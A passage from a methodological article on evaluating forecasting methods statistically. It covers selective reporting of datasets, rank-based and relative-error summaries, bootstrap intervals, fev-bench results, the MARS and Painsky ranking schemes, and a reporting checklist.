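Choosing which datasets to report also makes the p-value meaningless. Suppose two methods are equivalent and a researcher tests them on 13 independent datasets. The probability that the researcher's favourite wins on at least six of them is 71%. A paper that reported only six of those wins would show a win on every dataset and a sign-test p-value of 0.03. Readers could not tell from the error table or the diagram that the researcher had tested seven other datasets.

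The simplest protection is to fix the list of datasets before running any method, or to use every dataset in an existing benchmark. If researchers have to drop some datasets, for example because a method needs a longer history than they provide, they should name those datasets and give the reason. Readers can also check whether the chosen datasets match the ones that earlier papers used for the same competitors. If a competitor did well on the datasets in its original paper and the new study leaves out most of them, the comparison is unfair to that competitor.

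## Reporting the size of the differences

A critical difference diagram shows how consistently one method beats another, but not by how much. In the invented table below, method A beats method B by 0.1% on four blocks, and B beats A by 50% on the fifth. The third method is a seasonal naive forecast.

| Block | Seasonal naive | Method A | Method B | A / naive | B / naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
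| 1 | 100 | 79.92 | 80 | 0.7992 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 50 | 44.955 | 45 | 0.8991 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.993 | 7 | 0.6993 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.7982 | 1.8 | 0.8991 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | 12 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| **Average rank** | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | | |
| **Mean relative error** | | | | 0.90 | 0.78 |

A has the best average rank but a larger average error than B. The ranks would be the same if A's errors on the first four blocks were half the size of B's.

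The same conflict occurs in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026), which compares 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace. The tree-based model LightGBM has a better average rank than the forecast the company uses (13.39 against 16.84) and a lower RMSSE on 65% of the rows. But the company's forecast is significantly better in a test on the errors pooled over all customers and months. Pooling probably gives more weight to large customers.

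Kim and colleagues report several summaries next to the average ranks. The table shows four of their five options across the 14 pairs of dataset and trained base model. The online corrector, which adjusts forecasts using recent errors, is the interesting case.

| Option | Average rank | Mean change in squared error | Pairs improved | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged base model | 4.286 | 0 | – | 0 |
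| Online corrector | 3.429 | +7.86% | 8 of 14 | +65.18% |
| Static corrector | 2.214 | −2.17% | 14 of 14 | −0.09% |
| Three-forecast gate | 2.143 | −3.25% | 13 of 14 | +0.03% |

The online corrector ranks ahead of the unchanged model but raises the average error by almost 8%. Both of its large failures are on exchange rates. Without that dataset, the mean change in error would be −1.5%. Readers need both the rank and the mean to see that the corrector usually helps a little but can fail badly.

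### Errors relative to a baseline

The geometric mean of relative errors, used earlier on the small table from the Monash archive, has this formula for R blocks:

G = (product of E / E₀ over all blocks)^(1/R)

where E is the method's error and E₀ the baseline's. With the seasonal naive forecast as the baseline, G is 0.885 for A and 0.771 for B. The skill score is 1 − G, so A reduces the error by 11.5% on average and B by 22.9%.

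Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, explain why the mean of the error ratios should be geometric. Suppose a method has half the baseline's error on one series and twice the baseline's error on another. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the baseline. If the two swap roles, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the former baseline looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

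The choice of mean matters in their data, which cover 7,544 forecasts for 413 products of a consumer goods manufacturer. They asked whether manual adjustments by the company's staff improved its statistical forecasts. The arithmetic mean of the relative errors was 1.02, slightly worse than without the adjustments, while the geometric mean was 0.90, a 10% improvement.

Replacing the baseline multiplies every method's G by the same number, so it also doesn't change the order of the methods by geometric mean. B's error is therefore 12.9% lower than A's on average (0.771/0.885 = 0.871), whichever baseline the researcher uses.

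Within a block, researchers should average each method's errors before dividing by the baseline's average. *EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark of forecasts for European power markets, does this so that one calm day on which the baseline is nearly right cannot dominate the result. Suppose the baseline's errors on two days are 10 and 0.1 and a model's are 7 and 0.5. The mean of the daily ratios is 2.85, but the ratio of the mean errors is 0.74.

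### Win rates and average ranks

The pairwise win rate is the share of blocks on which one method has a lower error than another, with a tie counting as half a win. A's win rate against B is 4/5, or 80%. Adding other methods to the comparison can change the gap in average rank between A and B, but not their win rate.

A's average win rate is 80%, because A beats both B and the naive forecast on four of five blocks. B beats A on one block and the naive forecast on all five, so its average win rate is (20% + 100%)/2 = 60%.

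*fev-bench* includes a short proof that average win rates and average ranks always put the methods in the same order:

1. Suppose that on one block, L of the M methods have a lower error than method j and T have the same error. The rank of j is then 1 + L + T/2.
2. Method j beats the remaining M − 1 − L − T methods and gets half a win for each tie, so it has M − 1 − L − T/2 wins. This equals M minus its rank.
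3. Dividing by the M − 1 opponents gives a win rate on that block of 1 − (rank − 1)/(M − 1).
4. Averaging over blocks gives W = 1 − (R̄ − 1)/(M − 1), where R̄ is the average rank. W falls in a straight line as R̄ rises, so the orders are the same.

For A, the formula gives 1 − 0.4/2 = 80%, as before. The benchmark paper also proves that Elo scores, which turn wins into a single rating, give the same order if every model runs on every task. A table with all three measures therefore repeats the same ranking, and none of them shows the size of a difference.

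### Bootstrap intervals over blocks

A skill score or win rate is an estimate from a limited set of blocks, and researchers can use the bootstrap to show its uncertainty. They draw as many blocks as the table has, at random and with replacement, and recalculate the statistic. They repeat this about a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

With five blocks, the result depends on how often the fifth block appears in the draw, so probability theory can replace the simulation.

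| Times block 5 appears | Probability | A's win rate against B | B's error compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% | 0.1% higher |
| 1 | 41% | 80% | 12.9% lower |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 24.2% lower |
| 3 | 5% | 40% | 34.0% lower |
| 4 or 5 | 0.7% | 20% or less | At least 42.6% lower |

The 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 40% to 100%. The interval for B's error runs from 0.1% above A's error to 34.0% below it. Both intervals are consistent with no difference between the methods, so the table does not show which is better. A third of the draws leave out the only block on which B wins.

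When rows from the same source are dependent, the researcher must resample whole sources rather than individual rows. Islam and Mohammed's table has up to eight rows per customer, so they resampled customers. The company's forecast ranked 23rd of 25 in 1,992 of the 2,000 resamples.

### Why *fev-bench* does not use Nemenyi diagrams

Shchur and colleagues report an average win rate and a skill score for each model in *fev-bench*, then pairwise versions of both with bootstrap intervals from 1,000 draws. They prefer this to the Nemenyi test because the test is often conservative and gives only yes-or-no decisions, without the size of a difference. They put intervals only on the pairwise figures because an interval for one model's average score does not account for the tendency of all models to do badly on the same tasks.

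The table shows some of their results by scaled quantile loss, with seasonal naive as the baseline.

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0 |

Chronos-2 is significantly ahead of every other model, while the intervals of TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap heavily. The two columns differ most for AutoETS. It wins slightly more often than LightGBM, but its average loss is 27% higher than the naive forecast's, while LightGBM's is 21% lower. A critical difference diagram would place AutoETS and LightGBM side by side. AutoETS has a skill score of +2.3% on point forecasts, so its high average loss comes mostly from its quantile forecasts.

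The case against the Nemenyi test is only partly convincing. Its critical difference is wide because it corrects for many comparisons, which the bootstrap intervals do not. With 21 models there are 210 pairs, so about ten intervals would exclude a 50% win rate even if all the models were equivalent. The bootstrap also treats all 100 tasks as independent, although four of them come from the ETT transformer data and the leaderboard audit by Sikder and Pillutla counts only 39 families of datasets. Resampling families instead of tasks and correcting the intervals for the number of pairs would solve both problems and still show the sizes of the differences.

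Shchur and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depends on the mix of tasks. When they gave each data frequency equal weight, the order stayed nearly the same, except that an ensemble of statistical models overtook the neural network TFT. The ensemble rose from 45.5% to 52.7%, while TFT fell from 51.4% to 45.5%.

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its general model for tabular data ranked sixth of the 29 methods on the *fev-bench* leaderboard in September 2026, behind TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. The general model's skill score was 1.1 points higher than that of a version specialised for time series. Without a pairwise interval, a reader cannot tell whether this difference is due to chance.

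### Magnitude-Aware Rank Statistics

*MARS* builds the size of the differences into the ranks, so that a single diagram can show both. It assumes that higher scores are better, as with accuracy, and works as follows:

1. On each dataset, give every method except the worst the weight (best − worst)/(own score − worst). The best method gets 1, and the weight grows as a method's score approaches the worst.
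2. Sort these weights. Give the worst method the largest of them plus the largest gap between neighbouring weights.
3. Multiply each method's rank by its weight and average the products over the datasets.
4. Multiply the Nemenyi critical difference by the standard deviation of the weighted ranks, divided by that of ordinary ranks, √((k² − 1)/12).

A permutation test shuffles the scores among the methods within each dataset to check whether the methods differ at all. Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction compare the methods in pairs.

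The paper's first example compares three methods on 40 datasets. On 20 of them, A, B and C have accuracies of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.30. B's weight is 0.65/0.20 = 3.25, so its weighted rank is 2 × 3.25 = 6.5. On the other 20, the accuracies are 0.94, 0.95 and 0.30, so B ranks first and A's weighted rank is 2.03. A and B both have an ordinary average rank of 1.5, but their weighted average ranks are 1.52 and 3.75.

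The paper compares MARS with ordinary ranks in six invented scenarios. In four of them, ordinary ranks tie or favour a method with tiny wins and large failures, and MARS favours the steadier one. In the third scenario, both rankings put a steady method ahead of a volatile one, and MARS widens the gap. These scenarios show that the formula works as its designers intended, but they include no forecasting data and do not test whether MARS predicts results on new datasets better than ordinary ranks.

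The sixth scenario, which has eight methods with random noise, is less favourable to MARS than the paper suggests. Ordinary ranks separate all the methods, but MARS does not separate A, with a base accuracy of 0.92, from D, with 0.85. Failing to separate them over 40 datasets is a loss of power, because the noise specific to each method has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so A would beat D on about 99% of datasets. The paper instead presents the result as an insight, on the grounds that noise could reverse the two.

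MARS also assumes that gaps are comparable across datasets once the researcher divides them by the distance between the best and worst methods. This is doubtful for forecast errors. Negating the errors makes higher values better, as the formula requires, and gives these results for three methods:

| Errors on one dataset | Weighted ranks |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 9 |
| 100, 100.1, 100.2 | 1, 4, 9 |
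| 1, 2, 1,000 | 1, 2.002, 3.006 |

The errors differ by 0.1% in the second row and double and triple in the first, but both rows get the same weighted ranks. MARS therefore doesn't solve the problem of tiny wins when all the methods are close. The result in the third row is worse, because the method with an error of 1,000 gets a better score than it did with an error of 3. Its large error widens the range so much that all the weights fall to about 1.

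A method's weighted average also depends on the other methods in the pool. In the paper's first example, raising C's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45 on every dataset would change B's weighted average from 3.75 to 10.5, even if A and B stayed the same. For forecasting, reporting relative errors alongside ordinary ranks is safer and easier to interpret.

### The probability of winning the next dataset

Painsky's rank aggregation instead estimates how likely each method is to come first on a new dataset. The simplest estimate is the share of datasets the method has won. Painsky also gives some credit for second and third places, and chooses the weights by leaving out one dataset at a time and predicting its winner from the rest. With weights of 0.8 for a first place and 0.2 for a second, A in the opening table would have a (0.8 × 4)/5 = 64% chance of winning, B would have (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4)/5 =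 32%, and the naive forecast would have 4%.

On a benchmark of tabular datasets, CatBoost and XGBoost won equally often, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only five. Painsky's method therefore puts XGBoost ahead, at 27.8% to CatBoost's 24.5%. The method also predicted winners on held-out datasets better than counting wins did, with an average loss of 1.78 against 1.86 (p = 0.0075).

The method needs only a table of ranks, so it also works for forecasting. It assumes that the datasets are independent draws from one population, and if the pool included several versions of one model, they would split that model's wins. It ignores the size of the errors, so A remains the favourite in the opening table despite its larger average error. It therefore suits someone who wants the most likely winner, but not someone for whom the size of the errors matters.

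### What relative errors cost

Relative errors bring back some of the problems that ranks avoid. In the opening table, leaving out block 5 turns B's 12.9% advantage into a 0.1% disadvantage. *fev-bench* limits the ratios, which reduces the effect of one block but does not remove it. Raising one block's ratio from 1, where the method matches the baseline, to the upper limit of 100 multiplies the geometric mean over n blocks by 100^(1/n), which is 1.05 for 100 blocks, 1.26 for 20 and 1.93 for seven. A study with seven datasets should therefore also publish the result with each dataset left out in turn.

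The limits can also discard information. If the baseline is almost perfect on a block, as on the near-constant Danish series, every method's ratio may reach the upper limit of 100, so that all the methods tie on that block.

The baseline affects how large an improvement looks, but not the order by geometric mean. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same skill score formula as *fev-bench*, but its baseline repeats the last observed value. That forecast has a skill score of −45.4% on *fev-bench*. If it were the baseline there, and ignoring the limits, Chronos-2's skill score would be 1 − 0.527/1.454 = 63.8% instead of 47.3%, and TiRex's would be 60.5% instead of 42.6%. Chronos-2's loss would still be 8% lower than TiRex's, so this direct comparison is the better figure to quote.

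"Seasonal naive" can refer to different baselines in different studies. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses a season of four steps for weekly data, where another study might use 52. EnergyBench repeats the value from a week earlier, which is a weak forecast for wind and solar power, so relative errors far below 1 are normal there and don't indicate an unusually good model.

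### What a report should contain

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, recommends giving the size of an effect first, then its confidence interval, and the test result last. For a comparison of forecasting methods, others can check the work if the report includes:

- **The error table.** Publish the unrounded error of every method on every block as a file, with failed runs marked and the rule for replacing them.
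- **The rows.** Explain what one row is and which rows share a source. Islam and Mohammed's company forecast ranked second of 19 methods on total spending but 23rd of 25 on individual customers.
- **The error measure.** Give the formula, the season length, and the order of averaging over series, horizons and test windows.
- **The pool.** List every method, including variants and any that the researchers dropped, and say when they fixed the list.
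- **Training overlap.** For pretrained models, name the datasets they may have seen. Moirai-2.0 reported overlap with 28% of *fev-bench* tasks, and the benchmark replaces such results with those of Chronos-Bolt.
- **The tests.** Name the version of the Friedman test, the post-hoc test, the significance level, the correction for multiple pairs and the software version.
- **The average ranks.** Print them as numbers, along with the critical difference if the test has one.
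- **The sizes.** For the main comparisons, give the relative error with an interval, the number of blocks won and the worst block. Name the baseline, any limits on the ratios, and the units that the bootstrap draws.
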